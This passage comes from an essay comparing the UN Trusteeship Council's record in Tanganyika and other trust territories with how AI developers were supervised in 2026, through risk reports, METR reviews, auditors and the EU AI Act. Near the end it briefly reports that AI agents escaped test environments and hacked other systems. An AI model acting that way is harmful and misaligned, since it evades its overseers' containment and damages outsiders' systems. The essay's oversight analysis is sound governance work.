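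The recruits grew up mostly under the League, so their literacy is better evidence about the Mandates Commission than about the Trusteeship Council. Evidence from the later period is mixed. Dupraz, in *French and British Colonial Legacies in Education*, used Cameroon's 1976 census to compare people born on either side of the former Anglo-French border. Men born in the decades after partition had about one more year of schooling on the British side. In the 1950s, however, the French Cameroons spent more on education and overtook the British part in enrolment.

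This catch-up is weak evidence that the Council's supervision helped, because French colonies outside the system caught up as well. In southern Côte d'Ivoire, one such colony, men born in the 1940s had already closed much of the literacy gap with Ghana, while French Togoland stayed behind. Cogneau and Moradi note that Togo received less money from France in the 1950s. A government's own spending decisions explain these three cases better than whether a territory was under trusteeship.

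### What governments did with recommendations

Tracing particular recommendations over several years makes the effect of supervision on policy easier to see, although a government that acted on a recommendation might have done the same without it.

The UN Trusteeship Council's first mission to Tanganyika, in 1948, provoked a long and unfriendly British reply, which the Council circulated to its members the next year. Belgium's reply about Ruanda-Urundi was short and gave examples of suggestions it was already carrying out. But according to *The United Nations and Colonial Development*, Britain then appointed a committee to review Tanganyika's whole structure of government, in line with the mission's concerns. Within about two years of the visit, Britain also moved land policy in favour of non-African settlers by raising the limit on their leases from 33 years to 99, with some restrictions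 to protect African interests.

The constitutional review led to change, though not clearly towards majority rule. In 1955 Africans, Europeans and Asians each received ten unofficial seats on Tanganyika's Legislative Council, although nearly everyone in the territory was African.

**Administrative unions.** *The development of the B and C mandates* (1934) already described five years of protracted discussion about linking Tanganyika's government with those of its neighbours. In 1948 Britain set up the East Africa High Commission, which ran shared services such as railways and customs for Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika. According to a UN Trusteeship Council record, Francis Sayre of the United States raised the matter in the Council that summer, referring to article 5(b) of Tanganyika's agreement, which allowed such unions. The Council set up a committee to study the subject, and in 1949 the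 General Assembly asked governments to inform the Council before creating or extending a union.

The Council obtained information and explanations about Britain's East African union, but Britain kept the High Commission until Tanganyika became independent. The three territories then continued their common services under a successor body. Australia also went ahead with its union of New Guinea and Papua. The Council's scrutiny may have discouraged Britain from turning its union into a political federation, but Africans in Uganda strongly opposed federation, so it is hard to tell how much the Council contributed.

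**Corporal punishment.** The Council and the Assembly repeatedly called for the abolition of corporal punishment, yet Tanganyika still had it at independence. In 1963 the country's own parliament made caning compulsory for certain offences. The UN campaign had failed to persuade the colonial government, and the elected government did not make abolition a priority either. Abolition would have cost relatively little, so this case is a fair test of how far repeated recommendations could move a government that disagreed.

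The Council's best claim to have influenced policy is probably the creation of an elected legislature in New Guinea. In 1962 a visiting mission led by the British diplomat Hugh Foot recommended a parliament of about a hundred members, elected by universal suffrage. Two years later New Guinea and Papua got a House of Assembly with 54 elected members and ten appointed officials. This went much further than Australia's usual promises to study the question. However, a select committee of the existing legislature was already considering reform when the mission arrived, so the mission probably affected the speed and scale of the change more than the decision to make one. Papua got the same elections although the Council had no authority there, so the matching dates in the table do not prove that supervision had no effect.

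### Why Britain left Tanganyika in 1961

Tanganyika is the strongest case that supervision affected the date of independence, and historians can follow the decision in British government files. Britain successfully opposed the timetable that the 1954 visiting mission proposed, then tried to weaken the nationalist movement that made the same demand, so the files do not suggest steady progress under UN guidance.

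John Iliffe's chapter *The nationalist victory, 1955–61* (1979) argues that Britain wanted to establish multiracial government in Kenya and Central Africa, and was prepared to impose it on Tanganyika to help achieve this, even though that meant neglecting the territory's preparation for independence. In August 1955 the governor, Edward Twining, met the Colonial Secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd. Lennox-Boyd probably approved a campaign against Julius Nyerere's party, the Tanganyika African National Union (TANU), but this is an inference because no record of the meeting was available when Iliffe wrote. Most of the unofficial members of the legislature then signed the announcement of a rival, the United Tanganyika Party, whose general director was a former official of the British Conservative Party. The creation of this party shows how much political freedom an administering authority still had under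 UN supervision.

The Council's own pressure also eased for a time. According to Council records, one delegate said during a debate that the 1957 mission to Tanganyika had given British policy a "general endorsement". A government that expected such reports had less reason to hurry.

At a meeting in January 1959, ministers and East African governors still expected Britain to stay for years. People who knew of the discussions later gave the likely date for Tanganyika's independence as 1970 or even 1974. In May 1960 a new Colonial Secretary, Iain Macleod, brought the timetable forward sharply, mainly because of pressure from nationalists and from abroad. More immediately, Nyerere had changed his mind and now wanted to move faster, and Britain needed to show its good faith to the other members of the Commonwealth. Events in Somaliland also influenced the decision. Macleod had met a UN visiting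 mission on 25 April, and met separately with the American delegate Mason Sears the same day.

The files therefore show that the United Nations was one of the pressures on Macleod, but not clearly the strongest. Of these pressures, events in Somaliland are the most interesting for judging trusteeship. Italy's trusteeship there was about to reach its deadline, and Britain granted neighbouring British Somaliland independence in June 1960 so that the two could unite. That made it awkward to keep Tanganyika waiting another decade. If this reasoning is right, one trusteeship agreement hastened independence in both an ordinary colony and another trust territory, but through its fixed end date rather than through the Council's annual examination of Tanganyika.

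Pressure inside Tanganyika was strong by then. In *The Winds and Wounds of Change*, the former British official Eberlie recalls that when he returned in January 1961, he was struck by how strident the popular demand for independence had become. TANU had won the election of September 1960 even though only people with jobs or property could vote. Britain and the Tanganyikan government chose the date of independence, and the United Nations' role was to approve it. At a conference in March 1961 the two governments agreed on 28 December, and Britain undertook to propose a UN resolution ending the trusteeship on that date, according to the Colonial Office's *Tanganyika Constitutional Conference* (1961). They later moved the date to 9 December.

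### The historians' debate

People have argued about whether international supervision mattered since the mandates began. According to 1914-1918-online's *Post-war Colonial Administration (Africa)*, idealistic observers in the 1920s and 1930s saw a decisive break with colonialism and often exaggerated what the League could do, while scholars in the 1960s and 1970s stressed the continuity with empire. Writers on the trusteeship system disagree in much the same way.

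**Supervision restrained governments and hastened their departure.** *Voices from Tanganyika* (Lohrmann 2008) gives the strongest version of this view for a single territory. It holds that trust status was a decisive factor in when and how Tanganyika became independent, because Africans exploited it through petitions and by manipulating visiting missions. On this account, the Council was effective because TANU knew how to use it, which fits the evidence better than the view that the Council persuaded Britain by argument. In 1955, TANU could demand a date for independence with the support of three members of a UN mission, an advantage that nationalists in Kenya did not have.

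Britain resisted those demands for five years and gave way when the rest of its African policy was changing too. Uganda and Kenya became independent within about two years of Tanganyika, so trust status can have gained Tanganyika only a fairly short lead. That gap may understate the effect of trust status, however, because Tanganyika's date also made it harder for Britain to hold back neighbouring territories. The dates do not show that trust status was decisive, but it very likely affected the order in which the three became independent.

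**Supervision mainly made governments explain themselves.** This view follows Susan Pedersen's work on the mandates. HistoryCast's *Genf 1920* also stresses publicity. The League published the evidence it took from colonial officials, so the public could see how they governed.

The Trusteeship Council did this on a larger scale. Some of its records also reached the territories. In 1951 the Colonial Secretary told Parliament that the government's public relations officer in Tanganyika received large quantities for distribution, according to Hansard's *Trusteeship Council's Proceedings* (1951). It is unclear how many Africans read them, but a literate activist could learn what Britain had said in New York about the territory and dispute it.

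Private French papers are good evidence that governments felt this pressure. An internal Foreign Ministry report quoted in *Defending Empire at the United Nations* warned that the UN committee on ordinary colonies wanted a system of control comparable to trusteeship. In 1952 the Overseas Ministry told its high commissioners that France still sent the committee information "out of pure courtesy". Officials had little reason to exaggerate their worries in papers they did not expect to publish, and they would probably not have worried so much about trusteeship spreading to France's other colonies if they had thought it harmless.

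Having to justify a policy does not always improve it, though. Pedersen found that the mandates system sometimes made colonial rule worse, and the historian Mark Mazower has argued that many people after the war saw the United Nations as a way to preserve empire. A government could also use the language of trusteeship against its critics. Twining, for example, later claimed that TANU's original policy of "Africa for the Africans" violated the trusteeship agreement. Publicity gave both sides new arguments, but the administering authority had more officials to make its case.

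Still, the evidence for this second view is the most consistent. The view explains why governments resented the Council so much while conceding so little in individual cases. It is also compatible with the fourth possible effect, on the standing of local movements. Nyerere and Sylvanus Olympio could speak to the world as representatives of their people before their own governments recognised them as national leaders. This standing did not protect people whom a government was determined to crush, as the fate of Ruben Um Nyobé in the French Cameroons showed.

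**Nationalism and the wider end of empire brought the territories to independence.** Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, studied the breakdown of Western overseas empires over almost five centuries. The rate of decolonisation varied greatly between historical periods, but hardly at all with how long a territory had been a dependency. If colonies had become independent as they gradually became ready, the length of colonial rule should have mattered. Strang concluded that the main causes lay outside the individual territory. The political scientist Reinalda adds that by the end of the 1950s colonial powers increasingly saw their colonies as a burden.

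A general wave of independence explains why most trusteeships ended in the same few years as so many colonies. It is also the hardest objection for the Council's defenders to answer, since the trust territories would have become independent whether or not anyone examined their annual reports. But a study of that general pattern is not designed to explain why Tanganyika became independent before Kenya, or why Nauru's claim survived its independence. The causes outside a territory can also include the United Nations itself.

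Crawford (2002) offers a way to connect the two. Her study of five hundred years of colonialism, slavery and forced labour treats ethical arguments as a cause of political change, with effects as real as those of military force. On that view, the Council may have helped make colonial rule harder to defend everywhere, including in places it never supervised. This is plausible, and the French papers offer some support, but it is very difficult to test because an effect that reached every colony at once leaves no unaffected territory for comparison.

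## Which devices could be used to supervise developers of advanced AI

The best-supported claim in the Council's favor is that it made powerful governments explain themselves. Many people now want developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, to do the same.

Research on AI governance mostly takes its precedents from bodies other than the Trusteeship Council. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars often discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency, and also draw on bodies such as the UN's climate panel and its civil aviation organisation. But in *The Opportunity in the Storm*, Damodaran (2025), a former UN official, regards AI as part of the global commons and proposes reviving the Council to act as its trustee. SDG Action's *A new trustee for the global commons* makes a similar proposal for climate change, in partly identical wording,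 which suggests that the idea depends little on the specifics of AI.

Unlike the old Council, Damodaran's would rely on academic networks to gather and condense the evidence, so it would not have to spend time listening to individual experts or organisations. He does not discuss annual reports, petitions or visiting missions. The device-by-device comparison below therefore compares the old Council's record with what developers and regulators did in 2025 and 2026.

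### Four premises

The case for borrowing the Council's devices has four premises:

1. A developer holds power over people who cannot remove it.
2. An overseer can identify those people and hear them.
3. The overseer can learn things that the developer does not volunteer.
4. Some authority stands above both the developer and the overseer.

Petitions depend mainly on the second premise, reports and visits on the third, and any remedy on the fourth.

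The first premise is only partly true. Britain made Tanganyika's laws, ran its courts and could clear families off their farms. No developer has such powers, and a dissatisfied customer can usually switch to a competitor. The premise is stronger for people who are at risk but are not customers, since someone whose computer is attacked with an AI tool cannot protect herself by cancelling a subscription. Governments can restrain a developer, but most of the people at risk live outside its home country and cannot vote there, just as Tanganyikans could not vote in Britain.

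The second premise is the weakest. A trust territory had a boundary and a population, yet the United Nations still argued for years about which groups should decide their future together. Advanced AI could harm almost anyone. Some smaller groups are easier to find, such as a developer's employees or the victims of a particular accident, but people can complain only about what they have noticed. The Meru knew when officials destroyed their huts, but an AI developer's failures can be harder to notice. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed an eleven-month gap in an automated safeguard related to chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Anthropic itself had not noticed the gap earlier, so it is hard to see who outside the company could have petitioned about it.

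An overseer can learn a fair amount independently by testing a finished model. The US government's testing centre has evaluated AI models more than 40 times, including some that never reached the public, according to The Next Web. Developers often give the centre versions with weaker safeguards so that it can look for dangerous abilities. An outside overseer will find it much harder to learn how a developer uses its models internally, how fast its research is moving or which incidents it has kept quiet. This requires access to the developer's records and staff, which the overseer can get only through cooperation or legal powers.

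The fourth premise holds better for companies than it did for colonial powers. A company is subject to the law wherever it does business, and a court can order it to pay or to stop. The Council could turn only to the General Assembly, which could not compel Britain or Australia either. Governments may not want to use their authority over companies, however. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed an AI safety accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The federal task force that followed has taken a sterner tone, telling developers to report incidents and warning that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The premise fails for any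 dispute between the United States and China, because no authority stands above them.

### Developers never accepted a trust

An administering authority had agreed to govern a territory on behalf of its inhabitants, without sovereignty over them. An AI developer, by contrast, owns its models and has made no comparable promise to the public. The White House accord on frontier AI safety is voluntary and only "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and it does not make the companies trustees for anyone.

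The objection about consent is weaker than it first appears. Consent mattered under the Charter because a state could stay out of the trusteeship system, as South Africa did. A statute applies to a company whether or not it consents, though the company can withdraw a product or move some of its work. Governments already inspect banks and drug manufacturers that never agreed to act as trustees.

The objection is right about the purpose of trusteeship. The Council could ask a government every year what it had done to prepare the inhabitants to replace it. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's SB 53, the two laws most relevant here, provides for the public to eventually take over from a developer. A supervisor can ask a developer about risks and safeguards, but target dates, plebiscites and termination have no obvious counterpart.

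### Published risk reports

Anthropic's 186-page risk report covering February to July 2026 came out on 14 August, while New Guinea's report for 1947–48 took more than seven months to reach New York.

The more important difference is who wrote the questions. Administering states had a large part in drafting the Council's questionnaire, but none of them could change it alone. Anthropic organises its *Risk Report* (2026) around its own safety policy, and the report lists recent changes to that policy's threshold for automated research, to the dates the reports cover and to the scope of redactions. A company that sets both the questions and the standard for passing can answer honestly and still leave out what an outsider would have asked. The Council's questionnaire was also public, whereas outsiders do not know what the American government asks. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release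 AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House would not publish the framework for evaluating models that it had just reviewed with several developers.

METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, made a clear difference as an outside reader that autumn. It read a private version of the August report and examined some of the data behind it. One question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company had publicly called the work significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that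 one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration, mainly by presenting a close judgment as settled. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in its amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing does not prove that METR's review prompted the statement, but the Trusteeship Council rarely saw a government act within a week.

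In May, METR (2026) had also reviewed the previous report, from February, and concluded that it did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it cited a staff survey that had problems with its sample size and framing. The Council also returned to the same subject each time, which was one of its better habits. In 1950 the Assembly asked for a record of what each government had done about earlier recommendations, and a regulator could easily require the same from developers.

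Readers still could not check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR did have the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This right is worth copying because readers then at least know where the gaps are.

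Anthropic also included criticism in the August report itself by having Claude review one section and publishing the result. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review's criticisms were that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, and that part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It deserves credit for publishing them, but a review by a company's own product is not equivalent to criticism from a hostile delegate.

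Reporting would have to become much faster. The Council questioned Australia about New Guinea a year after the period under review. METR published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June (METR, 2026) and one for its successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, twelve weeks later, on 1 September (METR, 2026). An annual report could miss several models. Even METR's November review covered models from almost four months earlier.

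Public launches are also a poor guide to when reports should be due, because a developer's staff may use a model long before its release, or use one that the company never releases. Brinsa therefore singles out the day a model becomes available to most employees. A duty to report by that date would probably be more useful than any fixed interval. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly meets this need. It requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and normally to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

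The Trusteeship Council questioned special representatives in public. They had to appear before it and answer rival governments on the record, and evasive answers went into the minutes. AI developers face no such questioning, and METR's interviews with Anthropic staff were private. A congressional hearing would come closer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, partly so that members can see METR's full report.

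### Visits, auditors and inspectors

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held some fifteen interviews. This took somewhat more staff time than the 1954 visit to Tanganyika, where four people spent five weeks. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

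Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected but could decline individual requests, so the access depended on the company's goodwill. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and did not receive access to them.

Anthropic's outside reviewers had less freedom to publish than the Council's visiting missions, which could publish their reports without the government's consent. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's November assessment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the company could also have vetoed publication of a lighter review in October. Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. Still, an overseer that needs permission to publish may soften a draft before anyone asks it to.

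Under the White House accord, outside auditors should soon become more common. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to do:

| What each company agreed to | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
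| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Bring basic company standards for those controls into effect | End of January 2027 |
| Convene independent directors to check compliance (an aim, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The companies also hire the auditors, so an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Rikhi Jaipal of India had no such reason on his mission to Tanganyika, because the Council, not the government under inspection, chose which states supplied a mission's members. A simple change would be for a public body to choose the auditor and the company to pay.

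It would also help if one team inspected several developers. Council members argued that people who had seen all four Pacific territories could judge each one better. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot along these lines that METR ran in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The European Commission has much stronger powers than any visiting mission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Under Article 92 of the AI Act it can appoint independent experts and set a deadline for a company to give access. The Trusteeship Council had to agree the dates of its visits with the government concerned and could not punish anyone. But the Commission's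 powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence yet of what they achieve.

Visits every three years would be too infrequent for companies that release a new model every few months. The Advisory Council in Somaliland is a better precedent, because its members lived in the territory and could follow a measure from proposal to enforcement. A small team based at a large developer could do the same. Such a team might fail for the reasons Egypt complained about in Somaliland, where Italy decided which matters were important enough to raise and sometimes raised them after they had taken effect. The team would therefore need a list of events that the developer had to report in advance, such as the start of a large training run.

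### Complaints and whistleblowers

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. But for general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises, Article 89 expressly gives a right to complain only to companies that build products on them. The Commission's AI Office has run a confidential channel for whistleblowers since November 2025, and the EU's general law against retaliation has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

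SB 53 mainly covers reports by insiders. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and send those who use it monthly updates on the investigation. The law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public report critical safety incidents.

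Whistleblowers get better protection than the Council's petitioners, whose names normally went to the government they were complaining about. They also lose less by staying anonymous, because a regulator with power to demand documents can investigate a tip without knowing who sent it, whereas the Council usually left unsigned letters to its annual review.

An employee, however, is more like a district officer who writes to New York than a villager who lives under that officer's rule. Insiders know far more than the public about hidden risks, so it makes sense to rely on them for those, but they cannot speak for people who object to what a developer is doing openly. A Marshallese petitioner could ask for the nuclear tests to stop altogether. Some of the most useful petitions made political demands like this, which no employee was in a position to make.

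The most valuable part of the Council's procedure was the duty to respond. Members circulated a specific complaint, the government normally had to answer it in writing, and the petitioner received a decision, however weak. Article 85 of the EU AI Act requires an authority to take a complaint into account but does not entitle the complainant to a reasoned decision. California's SB 53 provides for anonymous, aggregated yearly summaries of incident and whistleblower reports from 2027. These should reveal trends without exposing anyone, but nobody will be able to follow a single complaint from start to finish, as historians can with the Meru petition. A regulator could make this possible by publishing each complaint without the complainant's name, alongside the developer's reply.

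The number of complaints would be a problem, as it was in 1956, when 35,000 communications from the French Cameroons overwhelmed the Council. AI systems can now write complaints almost for free, so volume would be even weaker evidence of public feeling than it was then. Sorting complaints by whether they contain a new, checkable fact would be safer than sorting them by subject, which is how the Council handled the letters about the unrest of 1955.

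Neither law has an equivalent of oral hearings. They would be cheap to add, but somebody would have to decide who could speak for the people affected, and that decision would be open to dispute because no territory defines the group.

### Who has the votes

Half of the Council's votes belonged to governments under its supervision. Anthropic has divided power internally in a somewhat similar way. According to Fortune's October 2026 account of its filing to go public, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control once fewer than three of them have remained in that company for 90 days.

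Anthropic's arrangement only loosely resembles parity on the Trusteeship Council, which gave two groups equal votes on the same questions, so neither could pass anything alone. At Anthropic, each group prevails on different questions. The trustees choose most of the directors, while the founders can outvote every other shareholder on nearly everything else. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so its strength as a check depends on the rule for amending it. Trusteeship agreements were harder to amend, because the governing state and the United Nations both had to consent.

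The trust is also a check within one company, and its trustees do not supervise other developers or represent outside governments. A supervisory body with equal numbers of developers and outsiders would be closer to the Council, but the Council's record gives reasons to be wary of such a body. Tied votes on the Council favoured members who wanted no change, though critics could still turn to the General Assembly. If developers held half the seats and outsiders had nowhere to appeal, developers would in effect have a veto. Damodaran cites a senior UN official who compares the major technology companies to the permanent members of the Security Council.

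Developers could usefully hold a minority of seats. Administering states knew what to ask one another, and France and the United States both criticised Australia's reporting on New Guinea. Developers would also know what to ask one another and, as commercial rivals, might be less polite than the states were. But they might also use the process to learn a competitor's secrets or slow that competitor down.

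The alternative is a panel of individuals, like the League's Permanent Mandates Commission. President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Commission also had ten members, and the League barred from it anyone whose post made them directly dependent on a government. An AI board would need a similar rule for developers' employees, and probably some protection from the government that appoints it. The Next Web reports that the White House pushed out a director of the federal testing centre, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days.

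### Exemptions for research and secrets

In the Pacific Islands, the United States could decide how far supervision applied in areas it had closed for security reasons. The EU's AI Act has narrower exemptions. Article 2 exempts models developed solely for scientific research. It also exempts any research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

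The scope of the exemption is now in dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. METR investigated the agents' behaviour in one such case, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web, and some lawyers argued that the exemption covered such testing. On 4 December Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

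The lawyers have a point, since the companies were running tests and a model that nobody can yet buy is not on the market. But the exemption makes most sense for work whose effects stay in the laboratory, and an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer is operating in real-world conditions, whatever its developer intended. The lawyers' argument is also weaker if the model was already on sale.

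The 1954 hydrogen bomb test raised a similar problem when its fallout spread beyond the closed area. The United States still had a duty to protect the islanders' health. Regulators could likewise treat the research exemption as a limit on inspection that ends when the research affects other people. But this would settle responsibility only after an accident. The Marshallese petitioned seven weeks after the fallout had burned people. To prevent harm, an overseer would have to see the most dangerous research beforehand, but a research exemption is most likely to cover that research.

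Who decides whether an exemption applies matters even more. The United States judged its own closures, and the Security Council never considered them. In Europe, the Commission will assess the research exemption first and the courts can overrule the Commission, so the developer does not make the final decision.

Redactions are closer to the American arrangement, because Anthropic decided for itself which parts of METR's evidence were too sensitive to print. It had a respectable reason, since the details could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A public inspector bound to secrecy could read the full text and state whether each redaction was justified without revealing its contents. The Council's record offers no model for this, because the United States barred the Council's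 missions from the closed atolls.
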